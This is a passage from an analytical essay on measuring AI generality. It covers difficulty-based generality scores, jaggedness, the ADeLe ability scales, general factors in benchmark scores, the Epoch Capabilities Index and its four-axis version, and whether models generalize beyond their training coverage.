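Dhar and colleagues, who also use "generality" for a model's expected score, restate this measure with a different formula for spread, S² = ∫(h − h̄)²ψ(h) dh, where h̄ is the average difficulty of the successes. Their formula gives the perfect step and the inverted system the same spread, about 3.2, because each has all its successes in a band five units wide and the band's position doesn't affect the result. They included the measure to separate systems that fail only on trivial tasks from systems that fail only on the hardest ones, but their formula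 doesn't do this, although the original does.

Difficulty ratings can also expose specialisation without a list of domains. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues give the example of two agents that both average 62.5% over six tasks. The first gets some marks on every task, and the second fails two tasks completely. The ratings show that the second agent is more general, although the first looks broader from its task scores. The second does well on easy items and its success falls off sharply as they get harder, while the first fails at one whole kind of problem at every level of difficulty.

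The choice of tasks still matters. A chess program tested on chess problems, from simple to very hard, might have an almost perfect curve and would then count as highly general within chess. The success rate at each difficulty is also an average, so it depends on the mix of tasks unless the curve is a perfect step.

### Results for people, animals and machines

In one test that Hernández-Orallo and colleagues analysed, 496 people tried to collect as many dots as possible in each of 23 mazes. Their mean normalised generality was 0.31. About 13% had negative values, meaning they tended to fail more on the easy mazes than on the hard ones. Some of these people may have used a trick, such as keeping to the middle, that worked only for certain layouts.

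In another test, 48 people and 12 computer programs tried to complete series of letters. The difficulty ratings came from Levin's Kt, a variant of Kolmogorov complexity that also counts running time. Two programs that searched for arithmetic progressions reached a high capability but were less general than most of the people. They solved some hard series with the kind of pattern they searched for but failed on simple series with other kinds.

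In a test of object recognition, people, macaques and six artificial neural networks saw a distorted picture for a tenth of a second and then chose which of two objects it had shown. People were the most general and the most capable. On the easiest pictures, people and macaques always scored above 60%, where guessing would score 50%, and none of the networks did so consistently. On a benchmark of simple learning tasks, however, agents trained by Q-learning, a basic method of learning from rewards, were about as capable as people and more general.

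Hernández-Orallo and colleagues conclude that humans tend to be more general than other animals and the AI systems of the time. They tested no language models, and their paper came out a year before ChatGPT.

The same data are relevant to whether a capable agent has to be a specialist, as Goldfeder and colleagues' argument about finite energy might suggest. Across 13 comparisons, the correlation between capability and normalised generality was mostly positive or close to zero. The only clearly negative one, −0.32, came from programs that classify iris flowers. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also explain why limited resources can favour generality. Easy tasks take fewer resources, so if all tasks are equally likely and equally rewarded, an agent succeeds at more of them for the same effort by covering the easy ones first. This reasoning doesn't apply to a company that sells a chess program,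 because its customers pay only for chess. Most of the comparisons also stay within one type of test, so they don't establish whether an agent that is good at mazes is also good at letter series.

A low generality score can also mean that the difficulty ratings are wrong. In one experiment, ten rats had to recognise a new odour among up to 72 they had already met. Their success rates stayed nearly flat as the number of odours grew, which gave them low generality. Researchers usually assume instead that a rat copes up to the limit of its memory and then fails. The rats may have been erratic, or the number of odours may be a poor measure of how hard the task is for a rat.

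### Jaggedness and the question of difficulty for whom

The same ambiguity affects judgments of generative models, which are known for succeeding on tasks that people find hard and failing on tasks that people find easy. Metz (2026), in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, credits the term for this pattern, "jagged intelligence", to Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI. Mitchell (2026), in *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay for the Yale Review, describes models that excel at some problems and fail surprisingly on similar ones. She notes that in people, one skill often predicts related skills. She quotes the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who said in 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

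Reading analogue clocks is a well-documented example. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the best model on the ClockBench test read them correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. The report contrasts this weakness with the gold medals that AI models can win at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as quoted in VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts*. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (2026), a paper from Google, claims more broadly that generative models still fail at cognitive tasks that are relatively simple for most people.

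The clock result dates from April 2026 at the latest, so it is weak evidence about models released since then. Developers who know about the problem can also train a model on pictures of clocks, so a newer model that reads clocks perfectly may still have other gaps like this one.

"Easy" here means easy for people. Suppose an evaluator rates each task's difficulty by the share of people who fail it. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers in one's head would rate very high, and recognising a friend's face very low. A pocket calculator can do the multiplication but can't recognise the face, so its performance on this scale is uneven. If the evaluator instead used the share of computer programs that fail, people's performance would look uneven, as Moravec's paradox implies, because they would fail at the multiplication, now rated easy, but succeed at folding a shirt, now rated hard.

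Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call a difficulty rating extrinsic if it comes from other agents' results. Such a rating depends on which agents are compared. If someone added many copies of an odd program that solves only a few hard problems, those problems would count as easy, and the ordinary agents would look odd instead. An intrinsic rating comes from the task itself, for example from the number of items to remember or the amount of distortion in a picture. It doesn't depend on the comparison group, but an evaluator still has to choose among possible ratings. For the iris flowers, the researchers tried two. One depended on how many similar flowers belonged to another species, and the other on how many conditions a decision tree needed to classify the flower. Which of 419 programs was the most general depended on the rating used.

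Evenness is still meaningful, but the evaluator has to fix the difficulty ratings before looking at the results. Otherwise the evaluator could make any system look perfectly general by rating every task it passed as easy and every task it failed as hard. Basing the ratings on human difficulty is also useful in practice, because people who delegate work to a model tend to rely on their own sense of what is easy, and a model that is uneven on that scale will fail at tasks they expected it to do.

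### Rating tasks by the abilities they demand

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Hernández-Orallo, tried to rate questions in a way that doesn't depend on which systems take the test. Their paper, *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, replaces the single difficulty scale with 18. The set of rated questions is called ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels". Eleven scales cover general abilities such as logical reasoning and attention, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how much material it contains, both of which can make it harder without requiring more skill.

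Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above. In a well-known psychological test, Sally leaves her marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Predicting that Sally will look in the basket requires keeping track of her false belief. The task may rate 4 for understanding other minds but 0 for quantitative reasoning.

GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks using written instructions. Five of the researchers rated samples by hand and settled their larger disagreements in discussion. GPT-4o's ratings were close to theirs, averaging 0.86 on an agreement index where values above 0.7 are generally considered good.

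ADeLe rates a question's difficulty separately for each ability, and the ratings do not change when a new model takes the test. The scales are still based largely on human standards. Zhou and colleagues noticed that roughly one person in 10^(l−1) could answer a knowledge question at level l, or one in ten at level 2 and one in a thousand at level 4. They extended this pattern to all the scales as a rule of thumb and left proper calibration to later work.

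Zhou and colleagues measure a model by drawing a characteristic curve for each scale and taking the area under it as the model's ability on that scale. To plot the point at level l, they use only questions that demand no more than l on any other scale. This makes a model's lack of advanced chemistry knowledge less likely to lower its score for logic. An ability of 4 means the model should answer about half the questions at level 4 correctly.

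One of the models they tested, the small reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, scored 90.5% on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K but 13.3% on the hard part of OlymMATH, although both are supposed to test mathematical reasoning. Its abilities in three kinds of reasoning were between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical GSM8K question demands no more than 2 on any of these scales, while the hard OlymMATH questions demand about 4 and sometimes 5. On GPQA, a set of science questions, the model scored 59.1%, slightly less than its 61.8% on the easier part of OlymMATH. GPQA demands less reasoning, but it also demands knowledge of the natural and applied sciences, which explains the lower score. On a single scale of reasoning difficulty, this result would look like jaggedness.

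Zhou and colleagues then tested whether the ratings could predict success on individual questions. For each of 15 language models, they trained a program to estimate, from a question's ratings, how likely the model was to answer it correctly. They report the results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

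| Questions to predict | AUROC from the ratings |
|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 |
| Questions from tasks left out of training | 0.81 |
| Questions from whole benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 |

A language model trained on the text of the questions did about as well as the ratings on familiar tasks, but it fell to 0.79 on new tasks and lost much more than the ratings did on new benchmarks. Microsoft's announcement of the work, *ADeLe*, gives an "accuracy" of about 88%. This appears to be the AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o, the most predictable model, and should not be read as the share of correct predictions.

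So these models' failures were far from random, and some of the apparent jaggedness comes from putting different abilities on one scale. Much remains unexplained, though, since the predictor ranks about one pair in four wrongly on an unfamiliar benchmark. The curves also cannot show how uneven performance is within each ability, because Zhou and colleagues fit a smooth S-shaped curve to the results and fix the success rate at zero at level 20, which would largely hide a dip among the easier questions.

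The questions were also text only, which excludes tasks like reading a clock face, and few reached level 5. The models ranged from the old Babbage-002 to OpenAI's o1. In a 2026 post, the ADeLe Team acknowledges that developers have released much more powerful models since the team designed this version.

### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that people draw the wrong conclusions from AI systems' odd failures. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and it is more general the wider the range of goals and environments. They think any single scale of intelligence is an artificial composite, because there are so many possible goals and environments and no non-arbitrary way to weight them. An AI system also works very differently from a brain, so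 they expect even a highly capable one to have different strengths and weaknesses from a human. They call this "strange intelligence", in contrast to the "familiar intelligence" of typical humans.

A single absurd mistake, such as taking a strawberry for a toy poodle, shows only that a system has a blind spot. It might show that the system was far below us if all minds lay on one line from less to more intelligent, but they don't. Optical illusions reveal blind spots in nearly everyone, and we don't conclude that humans lack general intelligence.

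Chilson and Schwitzgebel support this with research on adversarial examples, which are pictures with changes too small for people to notice that cause image classifiers to give the wrong label. Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that the classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the pictures that people cannot see. On this reading, a classifier's method works in most cases but fails in different cases from ours. Some researchers have instead taken the errors as proof that the classifiers never learned the concepts behind the labels.

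The argument also applies to successes. Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests, but that does not establish that they have human-level general intelligence. In people, such scores may go together with a wider set of abilities, but a machine may solve the same puzzles by other means without having those abilities.

Both conclusions are sound for a single test or a small range of tasks, which is all that Chilson and Schwitzgebel claim. The comparison with optical illusions is less convincing the more failures there are. Illusions are fairly special cases, and someone who suspects one can often check with a ruler, but a model that misreads half the clocks it sees is failing at an ordinary task.

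The formula for spread shows roughly how much a few failures should count. If the system with the perfect step at difficulty 5 failed 1% of the tasks between difficulties 0 and 1, its generality would fall from infinity to about 3.3, still well above the steady system's 1. If it failed half of those tasks, its generality would fall to about 0.5, below the steady system's, even though it would still do everything between difficulties 1 and 5. A system can therefore fail a few easy tasks and still be highly general, but not if it fails many of them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel could object that this again puts all tasks on one scale. They would rather give up the division into narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence, because they think every intelligence is narrow in some ways and general in others. But they accept that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure, so their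 view allows clear comparisons when the gap is large.

To apply this standard, an evaluator collects tasks from many subjects, including trivial ones, and sets their difficulty ratings before testing. A system is general up to a given level if it succeeds at nearly all the tasks at or below that level, whatever their subject. A narrow system that only looks broad fails at whole kinds of easy tasks, even if it solves hard problems elsewhere. If difficulty is rated by how hard people find a task, reading clocks was one such gap in the best models of early 2026.

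## Generality as a single ability behind many test scores

If a model performs about equally well across subjects, its scores could come from one ability or from many separately trained skills. Psychologists have debated a similar question about people for over a century, and researchers have recently applied psychologists' statistical methods to language models.

### How psychologists extract a general factor

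In 1904 Charles Spearman reported that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests seemed to have little in common. Psychologists have since found the same pattern across many cultures and sets of tests. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between people's scores on different tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. (A correlation of 1 means the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.) Spearman explained the pattern by proposing that every test draws on a single quantity, general intelligence or g, which everyone has to some degree.

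To look for such a quantity, a statistician first rescales the scores so that every test has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and calculates the correlation between each pair of tests. The next step is to find the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from person to person, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. This sum is the first principal component. If there are K tests and every pair has the same correlation r, then

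share of variance in the first component = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

If ten tests all correlate with one another at 0.5, the first component accounts for 55% of the variance in scores. If the tests are unrelated, it accounts for 10%, the same as any single test. When the first component accounts for much of the variance and every test has a positive weight in it, researchers call it a general factor. In people, a general factor typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance, according to Ilić and Gignac.

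Many researchers prefer factor analysis, a related method that separates what the tests have in common from what is specific to each one, so percentages from the two methods aren't strictly comparable. With either method, researchers have to decide how many components to keep. A common way to do this is parallel analysis, which repeats the calculation on random numbers and keeps only the components that are larger than those the random numbers produce.

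### Thomson's rival explanation

In 1916 Godfrey Thomson challenged Spearman's explanation by showing that the same correlations can arise without any general ability. Suppose a mind contains 1,000 small, independent abilities, and each test draws on a random half of them. Any two tests will share about 250 of their 500 abilities. If a test score is the sum of the abilities it draws on, the correlation between two tests is about 250/500 = 0.5, which is close to the average correlation between human test scores. A statistician would find a strong general factor in these scores, even though this mind has no general ability.

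In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g from psychological g. Psychometric g is the statistical pattern, which hardly anyone disputes. Psychological g is a single capacity that causes the pattern, such as Spearman's "mental energy" or the efficiency of a person's neurons. Thomson accepted a form of psychometric g but denied psychological g. Some later theories do the same, including one in which abilities start out separate and strengthen each other as a child develops.

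In Thomson's model of the mind, improving any one small ability would help with about half of all tests, so practice on one test would carry over to others to some extent. The mind he describes is therefore not a bundle of separate skills. A language model could be built the same way. For example, questions about law and history both require reading, so a model that became a better reader would improve at both without having general intelligence.

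### General factors in language models

Studies of language models use models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks. Most correlations between tasks were positive, with a mean of 0.56, but three factors described the results better than one. They interpreted these factors as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next token in ordinary text). Together the three accounted for 82% of the variance.

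The three factors were related, though not closely. Comprehension and reasoning correlated at 0.51, while reasoning and language modelling correlated at only 0.22, which could have been due to chance. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at language modelling, which would be odd if both depended on one ability. But 29 models are very few for a factor analysis of 27 tasks, and Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that their factors fitted the data somewhat poorly. Many of the models were also different sizes or versions of the same few systems, such as GPT-3.

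Ilić and Gignac used a much larger sample. They began with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removing near-duplicates left 591. Scores on the 12 tests all correlated positively with one another, and the mean correlation was 0.73, well above the human figure. A general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, and a weaker factor covered knowledge and reading.

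The factor is stronger partly because models don't get tired or distracted, so their scores contain less random error. It is also stronger because the tests were more alike than those in a good human test battery. Nine of the twelve came from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and none tested spatial ability, short-term memory or speed. The three tests of specialist knowledge correlated with each other at 0.98 or more, so they were effectively the same test.

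Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability". They leave open whether it reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning knowledge and skill that a model has acquired through training. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* overstates their position by presenting them as having settled on achievement. Ilić and Gignac also point out that a general factor does not imply any particular level of ability. Both weak and strong test-takers have a position on it, so a machine does not have to be as capable as a human to have general intelligence in this sense.

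*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found an even simpler structure in the scores of 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance and was strongly related to all ten benchmarks.

The number of factors can depend on how researchers scale the scores. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) studied 19 reasoning and language tasks from a public leaderboard and at first found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. When Kearns converted the percentage scores to a scale that stretches out differences near 0 and 100%, three factors replaced it, accounting for 41%, 37% and 14%. Kearns attributes the original factor mainly to model size, but the new scale alone split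 it, before Kearns added size to the calculation. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), an analysis of leading models from August 2026, the same kind of conversion instead made the first component stronger.

Zhou and colleagues warn that the choice of models and tests also affects the result. A sample that includes both tiny models and the largest ones will tend to produce a strong general factor, because the tiny ones do badly on every test, but a sample of only the five best current models might not.

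### Whether the general factor is weakening

Krakauer mainly asked how the general factor has changed over time. He collected scores for 39 models from 2019 to 2025 and analysed each period's models separately on four tests: MMLU, two mathematics tests and a programming test.

| Period | Models with complete scores | Share of variance in the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
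| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

He links the peak to a time when all the large developers were building bigger models and training them on more data, so their models improved at everything together. The last period begins with reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer thinks developers had begun to specialise by then, with some models improving mainly at hard mathematics and science, and others at recall and routine programming.

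Krakauer acknowledges that four models on four tests are too few to establish a fall to 64%, and parallel analysis can't be applied to that period. The comparison between the two middle periods is a little more reliable, though it still includes only seven models in each. With a fifth test, a set of difficult science questions, the share fell from 92% to 77% between them. Krakauer found no second component larger than chance in any period he could test.

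The correlations between test scores could also decline because models are nearing the maximum score. By late 2024 the best models had nearly full marks on several of these tests. Once all the models score between 90 and 95%, the remaining differences are small and due more to chance, so the correlations fall even if the models' abilities are as closely related as before.

Analyses from 2026 suggest that the general factor persists. In *One Capability or Many?*, the first component of the August 2026 scores accounts for 79.4% of the variance, and parallel analysis retains only that component. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), which covers 84 models and 133 benchmarks, 131 of the benchmarks correlate positively with the first component. Two dimensions are enough to predict missing scores about as well as this data allows. One separates strong models from weak ones, and the other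 separates benchmarks by subject.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI has turned this regularity into a measuring scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from 41 benchmarks into one number for each model. A plain average wouldn't work, because developers stop using old benchmarks once models master them, and few models have taken the same set. Epoch AI borrows a method from educational testing that can compare students who sat different exams. It assumes that

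expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If a is 0.1, a model 10 points above the difficulty should score about 73%, and one 20 points above it about 88%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known scores at once. The scale itself is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

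The formula reproduces the scores well, even though it gives each model only one capability number and could fit badly if models had very different strengths. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, notes, however, that one number cannot fully describe a model, since one model may be better at coding and another at interpreting images.

Epoch AI also ranked models on each of 17 benchmarks and calculated how well the rankings agreed. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, such as a coding test and a mathematics test. (Epoch's description of its method swaps these two figures, apparently by mistake.) If coding and mathematics were unrelated skills that developers improved independently, the second figure should be much lower.

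Part of the agreement between benchmarks comes from the spread of model release dates. One benchmark includes models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two in the same order. Epoch points out that benchmarks with such a wide range tend to agree with each other more than those that cover only about a year of models.

### Why a general factor does not prove a general ability

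Suppose a developer releases three models in succession. One team prepares legal training material and another prepares chess games, and neither team's work affects the other's scores. The models score 40, 60 and 80 on a law test, and 30, 50 and 70 on a chess test. The correlation between the two tests is 1, and the first principal component accounts for all the variance. Yet transfer, the improvement on one task caused by training on another, is zero. If the chess team had stopped work after the first model, the law scores would have been the same and the chess scores would have stayed at 30.

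A general factor describes differences between models, and something outside the models can cause those differences. Rich countries tend to have both better hospitals and better railways than poor ones because they can spend more on both, not because better railways improve hospitals. Similarly, an AI developer with a large budget can buy more computation, more data and more specialists for every subject, which can raise its models' scores on many tests at once.

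Krakauer lists further reasons why models are unlike a sample of people. Each model builds on earlier ones, most learn from much the same internet text, and developers know which benchmarks the public will look at. To remove the effect of general progress, he calculated how far each model scored above or below what its release date would predict. On the five tests, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations remained positive. The general factor is therefore not just a result of later models being better. But this correction can't remove the effect of budget differences between developers who release models in the same month.

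Kearns made a similar correction for model size, and the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. This drop is harder to interpret because its meaning depends on why larger models do better. The correction is right if they do better only because their developers also spend more on training data for each subject. But if a larger network is better at learning anything, correcting for size removes part of the general ability the researcher was trying to measure.

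A general factor also cannot reveal an ability that all the models lack, which matters for gaps like GPT-5's in long-term memory. If every model scores zero on a test, the scores have no variance, so the test correlates with nothing and drops out of the analysis. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) analyzes this mathematically and concludes that the number of significant components is only a lower limit on the number of separate abilities. Other abilities stay hidden if no benchmark tests them or if the models hardly differ in them. A set of models could therefore have a very strong general factor even if all of them lacked an ability that every person has.

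### The "deep" and "contingent" explanations

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds that would produce such similar rankings. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can only raise or lower this ability, and raising it improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many independent abilities, and each takes separate work. Models still improve across the board because customers want models that can do many things, and developers pay to improve all of these abilities.

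AI has at times seemed to fit each explanation. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and useless at everything else, as the contingent explanation predicts. Later, language models trained only to predict fairly unselected web text overtook specialised systems on one language task after another, which fits the deep explanation better. Benchmark scores alone would look roughly the same under either explanation.

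Epoch looked for a difference by running a principal component analysis on the scores behind its index. It included only benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores. The first component accounted for about half the variance, with positive weights of similar size on the main benchmarks. This is a smaller share than in most of the other studies, perhaps because Epoch's benchmarks are more varied, with tasks that include watching videos, operating a computer and building factories in a video game.

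The second component was barely larger than chance would produce, but it had a recognisable pattern. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating computers and office tasks but poor at vision and very advanced mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5. Epoch named the component "Claudiness".

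Epoch treats this as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic had concentrated on coding and on work that takes many steps, and its models were excellent at these but not exceptional at advanced mathematics. In a purely deep world, a developer could not improve a model at one kind of task and leave another behind. The evidence rules out only that extreme version, since models could still have a large general ability along with some separate skills. The calculation also involved filling in missing scores from models with similar results, which may have made the models look more alike than they are.

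Epoch considers developers' spending stronger evidence. Developers invest heavily in specialised data, such as practice environments for particular industries, and they would have less reason to if improvement in one area spread to all the others. Even this isn't conclusive, since training on one industry's tasks might also help elsewhere. Experiments that train a model on one task and test it on another measure directly whether improvement spreads.

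In the contingent world, developers can keep improving models at nearly everything, but only while they can pay for the data and computation each improvement needs. If money runs short, progress continues only in the subjects they still pay for. In the deep world, models would also improve at skills that nobody has worked on.

Epoch proposes a test to help tell the worlds apart. Evaluators would find a benchmark that measures something unusual and that no developer could have trained on, then check whether models' scores on it follow the general factor. If they do, the factor probably reflects more than a list of separately trained skills. Ilić and Gignac recount a similar proposal that the psychologist Douglas Detterman made in 2011, after IBM's Watson won the quiz show Jeopardy! He suggested giving computers new intelligence tests written by experts in human intelligence, without letting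 engineers add data or algorithms for them.

It is hard to know what is unusual for a model, because developers rarely disclose everything in their training data. A puzzle that has never appeared in print may resemble thousands of exercises that a developer generated by computer. Epoch also suspects a bias in which benchmarks become well known, because people pay more attention to tests that the best models do badly on.

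Haznitrama and colleagues ran something close to a small trial of this idea, although they designed it for another purpose. They adapted three psychological tests for ten models. The models had to find the missing piece in a grid of patterns, find tokens hidden in boxes, and work out a card-sorting rule that changes without warning. A model's average on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with its average on standard benchmarks, as the deep explanation would predict. But when the pattern test used pictures, its scores correlated at only 0.09 with the standard average. Their correlation with scores on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 was 0.87, though for only six models.

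Neither result is firm, because so few models were tested. The pictures came from a public dataset, so developers may have trained on them, and a model may fail because it misreads the shapes rather than because it reasons badly. Still, the low figure shows how a test outside the usual range can fail to fit a factor that seemed to cover every test.

### An index with four axes

A single scale also works poorly for comparing models with people. Most people solve nearly all of the abstract puzzles in ARC-AGI but do little better than guessing on GPQA's science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. In September 2026, researchers therefore published a version of the capabilities index with four axes and placed human groups, from average people to committees of experts, on the same scales as the models.

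Each model or human group has four abilities instead of one, and each benchmark has four weights for how much each ability counts. The expected score depends on the weighted sum of the abilities minus the benchmark's difficulty, so strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. The formula also accounts for the score expected from guessing. The researchers named each ability after the benchmarks that depend on it most.

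| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Leading models compared with people, end of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and ARC-AGI-2 | Probably above the average person, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, chemistry and biology questions, FrontierMath | Above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | Long pieces of work, such as those in SWE-Bench Pro and the Remote Labor Index | About level with skilled generalists |
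| Older question answering | Largely mastered tests such as BoolQ and OpenBookQA | Unknown, as nobody has tested leading models on them |

On the hardest GPQA questions, the best model scored 94.6%, experts in the relevant field 81.2%, and skilled people from outside the field 22%, slightly below chance. But every model since 2023 scores above all the human groups on the science axis, including models that nobody would have trusted with research. The researchers conclude that these benchmarks mostly reward recall across a whole field, which is only part of doing science.

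If recent trends continue, the researchers expect models to reach the level of domain experts in fluid intelligence by spring 2027, and to pass committees of experts on the agentic axis by mid-2027. These dates are very uncertain because there is so little data. Only 6% of the combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores from which to estimate four abilities. At first, repeated runs of the calculation gave different sets of axes. To get a stable answer, the researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that a new release in a model family usually improves on the one before.

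Even then, only six of ten runs produced the same solution. The other four produced a second solution that fits the scores equally well but places the human groups differently. In that solution, the leading models are still below the average person in fluid intelligence and are about to pass every human group on the agentic axis. The table reports the solution from the six runs, although nothing in the data shows that it is the right one.

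Four axes predict left-out scores much better than one does, so the single index loses information. This doesn't establish whether the world is deep or contingent, because the assumption that new releases improve biases the calculation toward abilities that rise together, and the calculation can't distinguish improvement that spreads from one ability to another from improvement that a developer produced separately. The axes also show how much a general factor depends on who takes the tests. One dimension accounts for most of the differences among models alone, but not once people are included in the comparison.

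To apply this standard, an evaluator uses familiar benchmarks to estimate a system's position on the general factor, then uses that estimate to predict its scores on tests its developers could not have prepared for. A system is general if those predictions hold across many unrelated subjects and if training it in one subject also improves it in others. A narrow system that only looks broad does well on skills its developers have worked on but scores far below the prediction elsewhere. Current models' scores on common benchmarks show a strong general factor, but this is not enough to meet either condition.

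## Wide training coverage or generalization beyond it

A strong general factor does not explain why a model succeeds on so many tests. Its training may have covered nearly all of the tasks, or the model may be able to do tasks that its training left out. These explanations are hard to tell apart as long as users ask only for tasks that the training covered.

### The sceptical hypothesis

Training coverage is the range of tasks represented in a model's data and exercises. A task counts as covered here if training included tasks of the same kind under the same rules. A new sum in ordinary arithmetic is therefore covered, even if those two numbers never appeared together. Success outside this range is generalization. A model's expected score on a random task is then

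expected score = c × s₁ + (1 − c) × s₂

where c is the share of tasks that training covered, s₁ is the average score on those tasks, and s₂ is the average score on the rest.

Suppose system A was trained on 95% of tasks, and it scores 90% on those and 10% on the others. Its expected score is 86%. System B was trained on only 60% of tasks, but it scores 90% on those and 80% on the others, so its expected score is also 86%. According to the sceptical hypothesis, generative models are like system A and look general because their training covers nearly all tasks (c is close to 1), even though they score poorly on the rest (s₂ is low).

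The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls language models "broad, shallow intelligence". They can attempt many kinds of problem, and their answers always use the right sort of language, but he finds the answers superficial and untrustworthy. One of his examples is the river-crossing puzzle, which in its classic form has a farmer ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage. If the farmer has only a goat, one trip is enough, but a model that works from the wording of similar puzzles may still give the long solution. Marcus was writing when OpenAI's o3 was new, so the blunders he collected are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. He also combines two separate complaints, that models are unreliable and that they fail to generalize beyond their training. A model can be unreliable even on tasks its training covered, and Deep Blue was very reliable within a tiny range.

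The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng takes a milder view in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*. He thinks training on the public web made these models far more general than programs that only predicted house prices or played chess, but that progress has become piecemeal since developers used up most of the open web. To improve a model in one programming language or one niche of healthcare, researchers find or generate relevant data, then clean, deduplicate and paraphrase it. To teach a model to use a web browser, they build many "RL gyms", simulated environments where it repeatedly practises a narrow set of tasks. In terms of the formula, Marcus thinks s₂ is low, while Ng thinks it is moderate and that developers raise the total mainly by raising c.

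### A thousand specialists and a table of replies

A system could consist of a thousand specialist programs behind one text box, one for tax law, one for French translation and so on. A router, a small program that identifies the subject of each request, would send it to the right specialist. The system would be broad on the surface and handle many tasks, but nothing one specialist learned would help the others.

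In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a more extreme machine. Its designers write down every sensible conversation that could take place within an hour. The machine finds a stored conversation that matches the current one so far and outputs the next line. It would converse as well as its designers do, and Block concluded that all the intelligence in it was theirs.

No real model can be a table of this kind, because the table would be too big. If a person could choose among 1,000 sensible remarks at each of ten turns, the table would need 10³⁰ entries, a billion billion times the number of weights in a trillion-weight model. A model has to use the same weights for many different conversations, which it can only do by exploiting what those conversations have in common. Marcus, in *Breaking news*, accepts that current models aren't literally lookup tables and can generalize to some degree,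 but objects that they have considerable trouble outside the space of their training examples.

The router is harder to rule out. Its specialists don't have to store every answer, since a specialist in arithmetic can add numbers it has never met. The three designs lead to different predictions:

| Observation | Table of replies | Specialists behind a router | Shared skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar task, new numbers | Fails unless stored | Succeeds | Succeeds |
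| Familiar task, changed rule | Fails unless stored | Tends to follow the usual rule | Mostly succeeds |
| Task that needs two subjects at once | Fails unless stored | Gets at most one part right | Can succeed |
| More training in one subject | No effect on other subjects | No effect on other subjects | Changes results in other subjects |

The last row includes changes for the worse. If separate programs handled mathematics and tax, further training in mathematics couldn't harm the tax program. So if that training makes a model worse at tax, the two skills must use some of the same weights, though they need not share anything useful.

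### Changing the rules of familiar tasks

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) took 11 tasks that language models did well and changed a rule in each. For example, 25 + 36 is 61 in ordinary base-10 arithmetic but 62 in base 9, where a column carries over at nine. Both sums use the same column-by-column method, so a model that had learned it should manage both. Other tasks used a version of the programming language Python that counts list positions from one instead of zero, and chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped.

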